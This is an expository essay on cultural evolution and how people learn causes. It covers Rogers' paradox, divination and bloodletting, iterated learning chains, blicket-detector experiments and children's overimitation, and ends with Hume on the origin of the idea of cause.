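Some snerdwumps learn alone. They always find out what works, but learning lowers their fitness by c. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which doesn't lower their fitness. The right behavior adds 1 to fitness and the wrong behavior adds 0. Between generations the world changes with probability u, which makes everything the older generation knew wrong. This simplified version appears in *Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution. In Rogers' own version, the world has two states, and a disturbance leaves it in either one with equal chance. Both versions lead to the same share of copiers.

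Let p be the share of snerdwumps that copy, and q the share that do the right thing. The learners, who make up 1 − p of the population, are all right. A copier is right if the world has stayed the same and the animal it copied was right, which has probability (1 − u)q. In the long run, then,

q = (1 − p) + p(1 − u)q

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

A learner earns 1 − c however many others copy. A copier earns (1 − u)q, which falls as copying spreads. With c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, the payoffs are:

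| Share who copy | Share who are right | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 89% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 77% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

As long as copiers earn more than learners, natural selection makes copying more common. Copying stops spreading when the two payoffs are equal, which happens when the share of copiers reaches p = (c − u) / (c(1 − u)), or 56 percent here. The average payoff is then 0.8, the same as snerdwumps would earn if none of them copied. Anthropologists call this Rogers' paradox.

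Every copied behaviour traces back, sometimes through other copiers, to an animal that learned it alone. When copiers are rare, that animal usually lived one generation ago, so a copier gets recent knowledge without the effort of learning alone. When 56 percent of animals copy, the knowledge is 2.25 generations old on average, and when 90 percent copy, it is ten generations old. The older the knowledge, the more likely the world has changed since it was learned. Copiers discover nothing new, and they multiply until the harm from outdated knowledge cancels the benefit of not learning alone.

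The population would do best with about a third of its members copying, but copying spreads beyond that level because a copier still earns 0.86 there and a learner earns 0.80.

The average payoff is still 0.8 if the world changes only once in a hundred generations, and copying then spreads to 96 percent of the population. Only 81 percent of the animals do the right thing, fewer than when the world changes more often, because so few still test for themselves and notice a change.

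Boyd and colleagues compare copying to cheating on a test, and they use the paradox to argue against the cognitive niche hypothesis. Pinker is right that social learning spreads the effort of a discovery over everyone who uses it. But if copying only saves effort, it also reduces the number of individuals who discover anything, and in the models the two effects cancel out. Boyd and colleagues add that the result is much the same when copiers learn from relatives.

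Rogers tentatively concluded that behaviour suits its surroundings better when people work it out for themselves than when they copy it. The Aché of Paraguay choose which foods to go after roughly as a simple model of efficient foraging predicts. Rogers suggests that the supply of each food may change too fast for tradition to be a good guide, so people have to judge for themselves. Hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and go out of date slowly, so he expects people to copy them, and he expects the techniques to fit local conditions less closely.

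Rogers also listed what his model leaves out. The snerdwumps in it don't favour successful individuals or better behaviours when they copy, never improve on what they have copied, and ignore how good their own information is when deciding whether to copy. A man who copies his uncle's bow and then adjusts it does at least two things that snerdwumps don't. Rogers left open which of these missing abilities explains why human culture is useful.

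### Copy first, then check

Snerdwumps either copy or learn alone. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added individuals who copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. The learner in the fishing example who treated an inherited bait as a first guess was doing this.

Suppose that everyone does it, and that testing a copied behaviour costs 0.05. Anyone whose copy fails then learns alone, so everybody ends up right. A copy fails only when the world has just changed, which happens in one generation in ten. The average payoff is

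1 − 0.05 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.93

This is well above 0.8. The whole population tests, but in nine generations out of ten nobody has to find anything out from scratch.

Copying and then checking also does well when learning alone is unreliable. *Model 18* simulates 10,000 individuals whose solitary learning succeeds only half the time. When individuals could only copy or learn alone, about 80 percent copied, and they were no better off on average than a population that only learned alone. When some could copy and then check, almost the whole population came to use that strategy. Enquist and colleagues found that it remains competitive unless copying is very inaccurate, the world is highly variable, or copying is much more burdensome than learning alone.

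In the tutorial, testing doesn't reduce a learner's payoff, but if it reduces the payoff enough, pure copiers return. A pure copier in a population of testers always copies somebody who was right, and so earns 0.9. Testers do better if they earn 0.93. But if each test reduces the payoff by 0.10, testers earn only 0.88, and pure copiers spread until everyone earns 0.875. That is still more than the 0.8 from learning alone, though some people are now wrong.

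The break-even cost of a test is u(1 − c), or 0.08 here. If the world changes only once in a hundred generations, the break-even cost falls to 0.008, and hardly any test is worth doing. On this reasoning, people have the least reason to check the traditions that have been reliable for longest. The farmers who ate unprocessed cassava in 1981 came from a district where nobody had heard of a poisoning.

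### Good evidence and bad evidence

Boyd and Richerson propose their own solution to the paradox, in which people use their own evidence when it is good and copy others when it isn't. A hunter may happen to see a wounded polar bear next to its tracks, or walk over ice of a certain colour on a windy day just after a thaw. That hunter can learn an accurate lesson with little effort. Most others will never see the same thing and would find the lesson much harder to work out.

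In their models, each individual inherits a threshold for how good their own evidence must be before they rely on it. Those with a high threshold usually copy others, and when they rely on their own evidence, they are usually right. Selection raises the threshold until people use a good mix of copying and relying on their own evidence, and the average payoff is then higher than in a population that can't copy.

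An invented extension of the snerdwump example shows why this works when plain copying didn't. Suppose chance decides how hard it is for each animal to find the answer alone. Finding it takes nothing from the payoff of one third of them, 0.2 from another third, and 0.6 from the rest. If nobody copies, the groups' payoffs are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, averaging 0.73. If they can copy, the unlucky third do so, followed by some of the middle third, until a copier's payoff is 0.8. The groups' payoffs are then 1, 0.8 and 0.8, averaging 0.87. In Rogers' model nobody gains from copying because learning alone is equally hard for everyone. Here the unlucky third double their payoff, and the lucky third provide them with something to copy.

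If good evidence is rare, the threshold will be high, and most people will copy others even when their own observations suggest otherwise. Boyd and colleagues think good evidence was rare for the problems of Arctic life, and the cultural niche hypothesis depends on people copying in this way.

### Useless practices that seem to work

In all these models, an individual who checks a behaviour learns for certain whether it is right. Real tests are often much less reliable. The invented villagers who chewed bark could have tested it on themselves for years, and most of them would have recovered every time.

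European doctors bled their patients from antiquity until the late nineteenth century, for many illnesses that bleeding did not help. One explanation is that people trusted the ancient physicians who recommended it. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) found the practice in anthropological records of many unrelated cultures around the world, which used it for different complaints and in different ways. So neither the prestige of Western medicine nor some real benefit is likely to be the whole explanation.

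Miton and colleagues suggest that people simply find bloodletting an attractive idea. They tested this in three experiments in the United States, where doctors no longer bleed patients as a general remedy, by passing stories along chains of people. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the versions that survived best were also the most common worldwide. In the last experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting.

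This is good evidence that the idea is easy to remember and reinvent, but weaker evidence about why people kept bleeding patients, since someone can repeat a story about a treatment without wanting the treatment. Some of the American participants had probably already heard of bloodletting.

Divination is trying to find out hidden facts by supernatural means. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) think that people who use it mostly want correct answers. Some anthropologists have argued instead that people use it to calm their nerves or settle disputes, so its accuracy hardly matters. Hong and Henrich point out that ancient Greek generals repeated a divination before an important decision, which would be strange after a favourable sign if they only wanted to raise morale.

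Hong and Henrich also report four months of fieldwork in southwest China among the Yi and the Wa. Of 76 villagers, 96 percent said that some diviners are better than others. When somebody falls ill, a Yi diviner may stir an egg yolk into a bowl of water and read from the bubbles which animal the family should sacrifice. A doubtful client can ask another diviner to check the answer by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client starts again and continues until a good sign appears. The villagers treat this as evidence, and it resembles replication, but the result is always favourable because they repeat the test until it is.

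The researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work. The average answer was 64 percent of the time, and 9 percent said they never work. The average may be a fair estimate of how often people get better after a ceremony. If so, the villagers' mistake is to treat an association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder, as an effect of the ceremony.

People who believe in divination don't necessarily believe everything a diviner tells them. Hong and Henrich (2025), in *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination*, describe sceptical clients among the Nuosu, a branch of the Yi, and diviners who try to show that they are honest and have nothing to hide. The clients care a good deal about accuracy and check up on the diviner, which is easier than checking whether divination works at all.

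To see how such a belief could last, Hong and Henrich simulated people who learn sensibly from evidence. Each simulated person keeps a rough count of the successes and failures of a practice that really succeeds 10 percent of the time. The count includes their own experience, what others report, and what they see others do. Three things can make them think too well of it:

1. *A head start.* Some practices sound plausible before anyone has tried them. In the model this works like a number of imaginary successes already in the count when a person starts learning. With little head start, people ended up believing in a success rate of 11 percent, which is about right. With stronger ones, they ended up at 22 or 34 percent.
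2. *Missing failures.* Diviners have a reason to advertise their successes, and believers tend to forget or explain away what went wrong. When people in the model kept 30 or 60 percent of failures to themselves, the next generation thought better of the practice.
3. *Actions that look like belief.* A sick man may visit a diviner because the ceremony costs little compared with getting well, although he doubts that it will help. His neighbours see the visit, not the doubt. This effect was small in the basic simulation. When the benefit went from five to ten times the cost, the average belief rose from 9.2 to 14.5 percent.

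The simulation shows that these causes are sufficient, but not that they are the actual causes among the Yi. It does explain why a lifetime of evidence isn't enough to correct the belief. Each generation starts with the same confidence in it and has to collect evidence anew.

Even if people hid fewer of their failures, learners might not make much use of them. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, had people design arrowheads on a computer over three rounds of 30 hunts each. In the last two rounds, some could look at designs that had done better than their own, others could look only at designs that had done worse, and the rest worked alone.

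| | Second season | Third season |
|---|---|---|
| Saw better designs | 822 | 797 |
| Saw worse designs | 638 | 627 |
| Worked alone | 626 | 639 |

People looked at the failures for as long as others looked at the successes, but got no measurable benefit. In computer simulations of the same task, simply doing the opposite of what failed did help, at least in the third season. Nakawake and Kobayashi suspect that people are biased towards copying. Failures are also harder to use than successes, because a bad arrowhead rules out only one design among many.

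### How a chain loses its evidence

Hong and Henrich's simulated people see some outcomes for themselves, but in other chains each person learns only from what the last one did, which researchers call *iterated learning*. In *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved what happens in these chains under certain conditions.

A Bayesian learner starts with a degree of belief in each possible explanation, called the *prior*, and adjusts it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. In an invented example, some growers believe that seeds do better when sown at full moon, and they sow then eight times out of ten. Sceptics do so two times out of ten. Each newcomer starts with a 70 percent degree of belief that the moon matters, then watches one older grower sow once. Seeing a sowing at full moon raises this to 90 percent, and seeing one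 at another time lowers it to 37 percent. The newcomer then becomes a believer with that probability, and is the next newcomer's only teacher.

Here are the chances that the grower in each generation is a believer:

| Generation | The first grower was a believer | The first grower was a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 80% | 48% |
| Third | 73% | 63% |
| Fourth | 71% | 68% |
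| Sixth | 70% | 70% |

By the sixth generation, the first grower's belief makes almost no difference. Even if that grower spent years comparing seedlings and found that the moon was irrelevant, the knowledge is gone. The chain has ended up at 70 percent, the prior that every newcomer brought.

It settles there because, when 70 percent of older growers are believers, newcomers see exactly the mixture of sowings they expected, so on average the evidence doesn't change their beliefs. If newcomers watched ten sowings instead of one, the chain would lose the founder's knowledge more slowly, but it would still lose it.

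The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, learn only from the previous learner's behaviour, know how beliefs lead to behaviour, and adopt each belief with the probability they assign to it. If they always adopted the likelier belief, the outcome would also depend on how much they saw. In the sowing example, half the growers would then end up as believers. But if the prior were 90 percent instead of 70, one sighting could never outweigh it, and everyone would end up as a believer. Boyd and colleagues mention laboratory chains with a similar result, in which biases too weak to detect in one person's decisions have very strong effects after several generations.

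Chains also lose information when nobody has a preference about the outcome. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, describe an experiment in which people adjusted a picture of a handaxe to match the size that the previous person had chosen. Each error was only about 3 percent, which the eye can hardly detect, but the errors accumulated, and the handaxes grew in some chains and shrank in others. Real toolmakers are partly protected from this drift because a handaxe that is much too big is awkward to use.

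Learners could avoid the loss by passing on more than their behaviour. In *Iterated learning and the cultural ratchet* (2009), Beppu and Griffiths contrast learners who see only what earlier learners did with learners who inherit earlier learners' degrees of belief. In the second case, each person can start from the previous person's conclusion and add to it. Suppose that the moon makes no difference, and that what each grower sees in her own field favours this by odds of three to two. The first grower starts with odds of seven to three that the moon does matter. If each grower passes on exactly how sure she is, after ten growers the belief that the moon matters falls to about 4 percent. Each grower tests only a little, but the belief she passes on reflects all the testing so far.

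Evidence can accumulate reliably across generations only if people report honestly how sure they are, and why. If growers forget their bad harvests, as diviners' clients seem to forget failed predictions, they will pass on misleading evidence.

### Choosing whom to copy

Each learner in an iterated learning chain must learn from one predecessor, good or bad, but most people have some choice of whom to learn from. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters for methods that are hard to discover and hard to teach. They divided 3,450 people into 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations, and asked them to put a sequence of unknown numbers in order.

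A few people discovered complex methods that worked very well, including some that computer scientists already knew. These methods persisted when the next generation could choose whom to learn from. In populations without that choice, they often died out, and people converged on methods that were easy to learn but worked less well.

So a small number of discoverers may be enough, provided that others can find and copy them. The wheel chains lacked this kind of selection. Such selection also answers part of Rogers' paradox, because people who copy the most successful, rather than copying at random, drop an outdated behaviour when it stops bringing success.

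Selection only helps if success is a sign of a good method. Sorting gives a clear result, and people can compare methods. The Yi also look for the best practitioner, but a diviner's record may be mostly luck. Suppose a village has 20 diviners who each answer ten yes-or-no questions by guessing. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will get eight or more right. Clients who choose that diviner are as selective as the people in the sorting experiment, but they learn nothing from their choice.

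Hong and Henrich argue that societies with modern science have partly solved this problem by giving the testing to specialists. Scientists run controlled trials and record the failures along with the successes, and most other people take their word for it. Ordinary people in those societies also inherit a general picture of the world in which the holes in a chicken's thigh bone have no connection with a fever, so they reject a diagnosis based on them without testing it, much as others accept it. Among the Yi and the Wa, a local doctor said that the main aim of health education was to persuade people to come to the hospital first. Those who try the traditional cure first often arrive after the illness has become more dangerous, for example when appendicitis has turned acute.

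## How children combine what they are shown and told with their own tests

Adults judge a new remedy partly by the general picture of the world they grew up with, but young children have much less of that picture. Psychologists now broadly agree that preschoolers reason about causes, although Jean Piaget, a pioneer in the study of children's thinking, argued that they were "precausal". Psychologists disagree about how much children work out from evidence and how much they accept from adults without checking.

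### Finding the blicket

Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004), in *A theory of causal learning in children*, compare a child's causal model to the mental map that lets an animal find a new route through a maze. They argue that children build these models much as scientists do, from patterns in what they observe and from what happens when somebody intervenes. Gopnik (2012) explains that a structure in the world produces some patterns of evidence and not others, so a learner can work backwards from the evidence to the structure. In a 2024 review, Mariel Goddu and Gopnik argue that human causal understanding differs from that of other animals because it is objective and general, meaning it isn't tied to the learner's own actions or to one situation.

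Gopnik's group built the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and plays music when somebody puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter tells children that "blickets make the machine go". David Sobel and his colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds that about half the blocks in a set were blickets, then brought out two new blocks, A and B. All the children twice saw A and B set off the machine together. Then some saw A fail on its own, and others saw A succeed.

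Before the first trial, four possibilities are equally likely: neither new block is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are. The child's observations then rule some of them out.

| What the child sees | Possibilities left | Chance that B is a blicket |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Neither, A only, B only, both | 50% |
| A and B together, machine plays | A only, B only, both | 67% |
| A and B together again, machine plays | A only, B only, both | 67% |
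| Then A alone, machine silent | B only | 100% |
| Or A alone, machine plays | A only, both | 50% |

The children always said that B was a blicket when A had failed to activate the machine, but only 31 percent of the time when A had succeeded. B was not on the machine in the last trial, so a learner who only strengthened links between things that occur together would have had no reason to change their mind about B. When A had succeeded, the youngest children said yes 50 percent of the time, as the calculation predicts. The older ones must have said yes less often, which is too sceptical, since A's success is not evidence against B.

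Children could also act on what they had worked out. When the experimenter asked them to make the machine go, the first group put B on alone in 84 percent of responses, compared with 19 percent in the second group. In another experiment, B did nothing, A started the music, and the music kept playing when the experimenter put B back next to A. The experimenter then asked, "Can you make it stop?" Children took away A alone 75 percent of the time, although they had never seen anyone stop the machine.

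Even two-and-a-half-year-olds can make the comparison that would have shown that the bark was useless. In one task, object A set off the machine alone, object B did not, and the two together set it off twice. B had therefore been on the machine three times, and the machine had gone off on two of them. In a control task, B had the same record but was always on the machine alone. Asked to pick the blicket, the toddlers split almost evenly between A and B in the control task but chose A 78 percent of the time in the first task, where they had looked at whether B made any difference once A was there.

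The blicket machine makes it obvious which things are causes and which are effects, but this is harder to tell when two events happen at the same moment. Laura Schulz and her colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets that always moved together, and said that one "special" puppet made the other move. The experimenter then visibly pulled one puppet, Y, up and down while the other, X, stayed still. Since pulling Y didn't move X, X had to be the special puppet, and the children picked it 78 percent of the time. In a control group, the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead of pulling it, and children picked X 31 percent of the time, no better than chance. The children used an intervention to interpret a correlation, which combines the first two rungs of Pearl's ladder.

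These experiments are good evidence that children can infer causes from a few well-chosen observations, but weaker evidence that they do so alone, because an adult chose the observations. The adult also told the children, falsely, that blickets make the machine go or that special puppets move other puppets. A hidden person worked the blicket machine, and the experimenter moved both puppets from behind the stage. The children took the adult's word about a hidden cause and reasoned well from it.

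Psychologists design these toys to resemble nothing that children know, so that prior knowledge can't influence the answer. Bender objects that in ordinary life people reason with a great deal of inherited knowledge. *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs* partly answers this objection. In that study, four- to ten-year-olds worked on a harder problem involving either the machine or butterflies. The study replicated earlier results with the machine, and children's answers about butterflies developed with age in a similar way.

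### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, found that children copy a step that visibly does nothing, while chimpanzees skip it. This is surprising if children are good judges of evidence.

Horner and Whiten worked with 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. A demonstrator pushed or dragged a bolt off the top of a box, poked a stick into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. Poking the top hole was useless because a barrier stopped the stick from reaching the reward. One box was opaque and the other was transparent, so that anyone could see the stick hit the barrier. Each participant tried both boxes, and Horner and Whiten counted how many of their pokes went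 into the top hole.

| Median share of pokes into the useless hole | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque and they couldn't see what the step did, and mostly dropped it when the box was clear. Those who started with the clear box seem to have applied what they learned to the opaque one. In follow-up tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, and a box without a barrier over one with a barrier, so they probably understood why the top hole was useless. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, finds the same pattern in ape research more generally.

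Copying every step is reasonable with the opaque box, where any step might matter, but it only wastes effort with the clear box. Psychologists now use *overimitation* to mean copying steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) introduced the term in *The hidden structure of overimitation* and tried hard to stop children from copying such steps.

An experimenter first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. He would tap a plastic jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which of these steps he had needed to do. He praised children who said that the feather was unnecessary. Then he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with some useless steps, told the child to get the turtle out "however you want", and left the room.

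The children copied the useless steps anyway, and those who had done best in training copied as much as the rest. A separate group, who opened the same objects without seeing a demonstration, rarely used the useless parts. On one object the odds of using the useless part were 147 times higher after a demonstration, and on the other two, 22 and 5 times higher.

The children didn't seem to be copying only because they thought they were supposed to. The experimenter gave each child a prize and said the study was over, then pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the three objects, children used the useless parts about as often as before. On the third they used them less often, but still about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

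In another experiment, the experimenter warned 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", like tapping with the feather, and told them to do only what was necessary. Their rate of copying was not significantly lower than the first group's, but with so few children a moderate drop would be easy to miss.

### Confusion or convention?

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children can't help seeing an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary. This habit misleads children only when an adult does something pointless. It usually serves them well, because they grow up among tools they could never figure out by looking.

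Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) set out the main alternative, in which children take the demonstration to show how one *ought* to do the task. A child may know that tapping the box doesn't release the toy, much as an adult knows that clinking glasses doesn't improve the wine, and still think that leaving it out would be a mistake. Overimitation passes on false causal beliefs if children are confused, but if they are following a convention, they can copy a practice exactly and still know which parts of it produce the result.

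Lyons and colleagues tested their explanation with a toy in two halves. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. When the halves stood apart, they performed it no more than children who had seen no demonstration. Even infants seem surprised when one object moves another without touching it, so a child is unlikely to believe that the useless action worked across a gap. This supports the causal explanation, but a child looking for the proper way to open a toy might also decide that an action on a separate object was not part of the procedure.

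The children also seemed to care about efficiency. On one object, the experimenter turned a cage by an awkward handle near its centre. Of the children who saw this and copied the useless turn, 78 percent found an easier way to do it. This fits the idea that they thought the cage had to turn but didn't mind how. Children performing a ritual might be expected to keep the awkward grip. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that most studies can't detect this difference because they record only whether a child performed a step. A child who taps once scores the same as one who taps exactly three times, and often the order of steps isn't scored either. Yet in many customs, such as bowing or prayer, the number, order and manner of the actions are what matter.

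Other evidence favours convention as the explanation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight tasks with familiar objects that required little causal reasoning. The children still copied useless steps, older ones more than younger ones, and those who copied a step tended to rate it as sillier. A child who thinks a step is silly probably doesn't think it necessary, though the children gave their ratings afterwards and may have changed their minds. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* reports that overimitation appears between 18 months and three years and grows into adulthood. If confusion were the whole cause, overimitation should shrink as people learn more about how things work.

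Children and adults also overimitate when they don't know they are in a study. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A team member posing as a visitor opened it with some useless steps while real visitors watched. Most of the children and adults who then tried it copied every useless step. Children therefore probably don't copy only to please an experimenter, but the visitors may have thought the steps did something.

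Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each one explains probably depends on the task. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment in which children copied less when the demonstrator used one tool for the useless step and another for the useful one. Many experiments, including Horner and Whiten's, use the same stick for both steps, which may lead children to think the stick does something useful each time.

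### What a lesson leaves out

Another explanation is that children reason about the person as well as the object. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011), preschoolers watched an adult perform several short sequences of actions on a toy, and some of the sequences produced a result. As an invented example, suppose a toy plays music after "shake, squeeze, pull" and after "knock, squeeze, pull", but not after "shake, squeeze, roll". A child who compares the three can see that the first action doesn't matter. Children in the experiment used such patterns, and some performed shorter sequences that they had seen only as part of longer ones.

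Given the same evidence, the children were more likely to copy the whole sequence when the adult seemed to know how the toy worked and was showing them. If someone who understands a toy and wants to teach you keeps shaking it first, the shaking is probably there for a reason, but someone who is still finding out how the toy works may be shaking it needlessly.

On this account, overimitation can be a sensible inference about a teacher. But the account does not easily explain the behavior of the children Lyons and colleagues had warned, who had good reason to think the adult's steps might be pointless. It fits better with the results of *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, in which Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues compared 39 children aged three to five with 21 capuchin monkeys. The children combined what they knew about the demonstrator with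 what they knew about the object when choosing which of two actions to copy, and the monkeys did not.

The same reasoning can lead children to explore less after a complete lesson. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several functions. *Can there be “too much” instruction?* (Glessmer, 2015) summarises the procedure, which involved 85 children in four groups. In the teaching group, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", demonstrated one function, and added "This is how my toy works!" In the other three groups, she broke off right after the demonstration, seemed to find the function by accident, or showed nothing. All the children then played with the toy, and those in the teaching group explored less and found fewer of its other functions.

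Bonawitz and colleagues think that the children drew a reasonable conclusion. A helpful teacher who knows a toy will show everything worth knowing, so whatever she leaves out probably doesn't exist. An invented calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has one function or several, and that a teacher who knew of several would stop after one only a fifth of the time. After a lesson that shows one function, the chance that there are more is

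(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17 percent

If the experimenter had found the function by accident, the chance would still be 50 percent, because she would have been just as likely to find it either way. An interruption has a similar effect, since it gives the child another explanation for why the lesson stopped.

So children who learn from a teacher get a reliable result quickly but are less likely to find anything else, much as the wheel students mainly tried settings that fitted the theory they had inherited. This does no harm if the teacher has shown everything, because further exploration would be a waste of time. But if nobody in the community knows the toy's other functions, teachers will pass on the belief that it has only one, and their pupils will have little reason to look for more.

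### Causes that nobody can show them

Children can test a toy by playing with it, but few can test whether germs cause illness. Still, children can sometimes infer that a hidden cause exists. If two puppets always move together, but pulling either one leaves the other still, something out of sight must be moving both. Gopnik and colleagues report preliminary evidence that four-year-olds reason this way. A child who does so can learn that a hidden cause exists and which things it affects, but not what it is.

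Children depend on testimony for things they cannot observe. Germs are one of the psychologist Paul Harris's main examples. Young children confidently say that germs exist although they have never seen one, so they must have learned this from adults. Many are also sure that Santa Claus exists, and adults describe him with equal confidence. If the evidence for both is what adults say, a child has no good way to tell the true claim from the false one. Mrs. C in Los Molinas could at least check what she was told about microbes against what she knew as an adult, whereas a four-year-old knows less and so has fewer reasons to object.

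*Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2012) describes children as combining what an informant tells them with what they have seen for themselves. Bender cites studies in which young children also ask for causal explanations, and keep asking if the first answer doesn't satisfy them. She regards teaching as indispensable for passing on explicit knowledge of something as invisible as causation.

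People who learn a new explanation may still keep the old one. Bender reports that people can hold causal explanations that seem incompatible and use one or the other depending on the situation. She cites research by Rita Astuti and Harris on how people in rural Madagascar think about death and ancestors. So a child who learns about germs at school may repeat the lesson there and still explain a fever at home the way their family does.

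### Outside Western preschools

Stengelin (2026), in *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development*, notes that more than 90 percent of publications on child development come from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The children in these studies mostly go to nursery, follow set curricula and spend time with adults who direct their attention and simplify tasks for them. Stengelin reports that overimitation is widespread in such societies, but that children in subsistence communities that put little emphasis on schooling are considerably less prone to it.

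Heyes mentions children in Vanuatu who copied more than American children, but *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes overimitation as robust across cultures. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* found a difference within cultures, with boys copying useless steps more than girls. Overimitation therefore seems to be a common human ability that communities encourage to different degrees, which would fit the convention explanation better than an automatic causal error. However, the experiments also differ in ways that could produce these results even if the children did not differ.

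Marin and colleagues list several limitations of experiments on children's copying. The demonstrator is usually an adult stranger, whereas many children learn largely from siblings and grandparents. Studies that have used parents, teachers, puppets or robots have produced conflicting results about whom children copy most. Some children get a toy or sticker for success. Researchers commonly answer children's questions with a stock phrase such as "do it however you want", but they less often report how they respond to other remarks, such as a child's attempt to correct the demonstrator. Hardly any tasks resemble a ritual, in which nobody expects a visible result, although rituals are an obvious place to look for conventional copying.

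The effect of teaching on exploration may depend especially on how children are raised. It relies on children expecting an adult's lesson to be deliberate and complete, and children who spend their days in nurseries have good reason to expect this. Children who learn mainly by joining in the work around them may see one demonstration as only part of what there is to know, and keep exploring.

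## Can the concept of cause, or an understanding of causes, be taught?

A parent who tells a four-year-old that germs make people ill relies on the child already knowing what it means for one thing to make another happen. Without that idea, the child could learn to repeat the sentence, or to say "germs" whenever somebody coughs, but would have no reason to think that washing hands might help.

It may be impossible to teach the *concept* of cause by telling, even if parents can pass on many facts about causes. It may also be impossible to teach *understanding* this way, since a child can know that germs cause illness because a parent said so, yet have no idea why they do.

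### Where the idea of cause comes from

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people get their simple ideas from experience, and he looked for the experience that gives them the idea of a cause compelling its effect. He did not find it in the events he examined. When one billiard ball hits another, an observer sees the first ball arrive and the second move off. Hume argued that if the observer could also see a power in the first ball, somebody who had never watched a collision could predict what the second ball would do, which nobody can.

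Seeing many collisions changes the observer. When the first ball approaches, the observer's mind moves by habit to the idea of the second ball rolling away, and the observer feels this pull. Hume took that feeling to be the source of the idea of necessity. Wu (2026) defends this reading in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* and points out that the feeling does not guarantee that any particular causal belief is true.

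Hume also considered whether people get the idea of cause from their own will, since a person decides to raise an arm and the arm goes up. He replied that someone who has just lost the use of a limb feels the same sense of command as before when trying to move it, but the limb stays still. People therefore have to learn from experience which of their decisions work, just as they have to learn from experience what happens when billiard balls collide.

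In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte gave a reason to doubt Hume's account of the collision. He showed people one simple shape sliding up to another. Viewers said they saw the first push the second if the second moved off at once, but not if it moved off only after a pause. Infants seem to notice the difference too. Wu cites an experiment in which Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble swapped the roles of the pushing and the pushed object, and infants reacted differently than they did to the same swap in events with a delay. The psychologist Susan Carey takes such results as evidence that part of the concept of cause has a basis in early perception.

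Wu accepts that these findings count against Hume's claim that a single collision gives the observer no relevant impression, but adds that infants' reactions do not show that they feel the second object *had* to move. Seeing a push is also much less than having a general concept of cause, which covers cases with no visible push, such as frost killing a seedling.

Other philosophers start from action. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price hold that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. People know what this means from doing things themselves, before they have a word for it. Nobody can set off a large earthquake, but Menzies and Price think people can extend the idea to events that resemble ones they can produce. James Woodward also links causation to intervention, but on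 his view X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, whether or not a person could carry it out.

Hume's example of the paralysed limb damages these views less than it first seems to. A child can learn that shaking a rattle makes a noise without perceiving any power that guarantees the noise. But "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so an account that starts there has to explain how the child acquired it. Wu discusses a computer model by Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that shows one way this could happen. The model starts with logic, an ability to track which things go together, some perceptual cues (such as signs that an agent is acting) and a symbol that initially means nothing. As the model learns laws connecting the symbol to everything else, the symbol comes to function as the idea of an intervention. Because the researchers supplied the cues,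 the model shows how a learner could build the idea from them but not where the cues come from.

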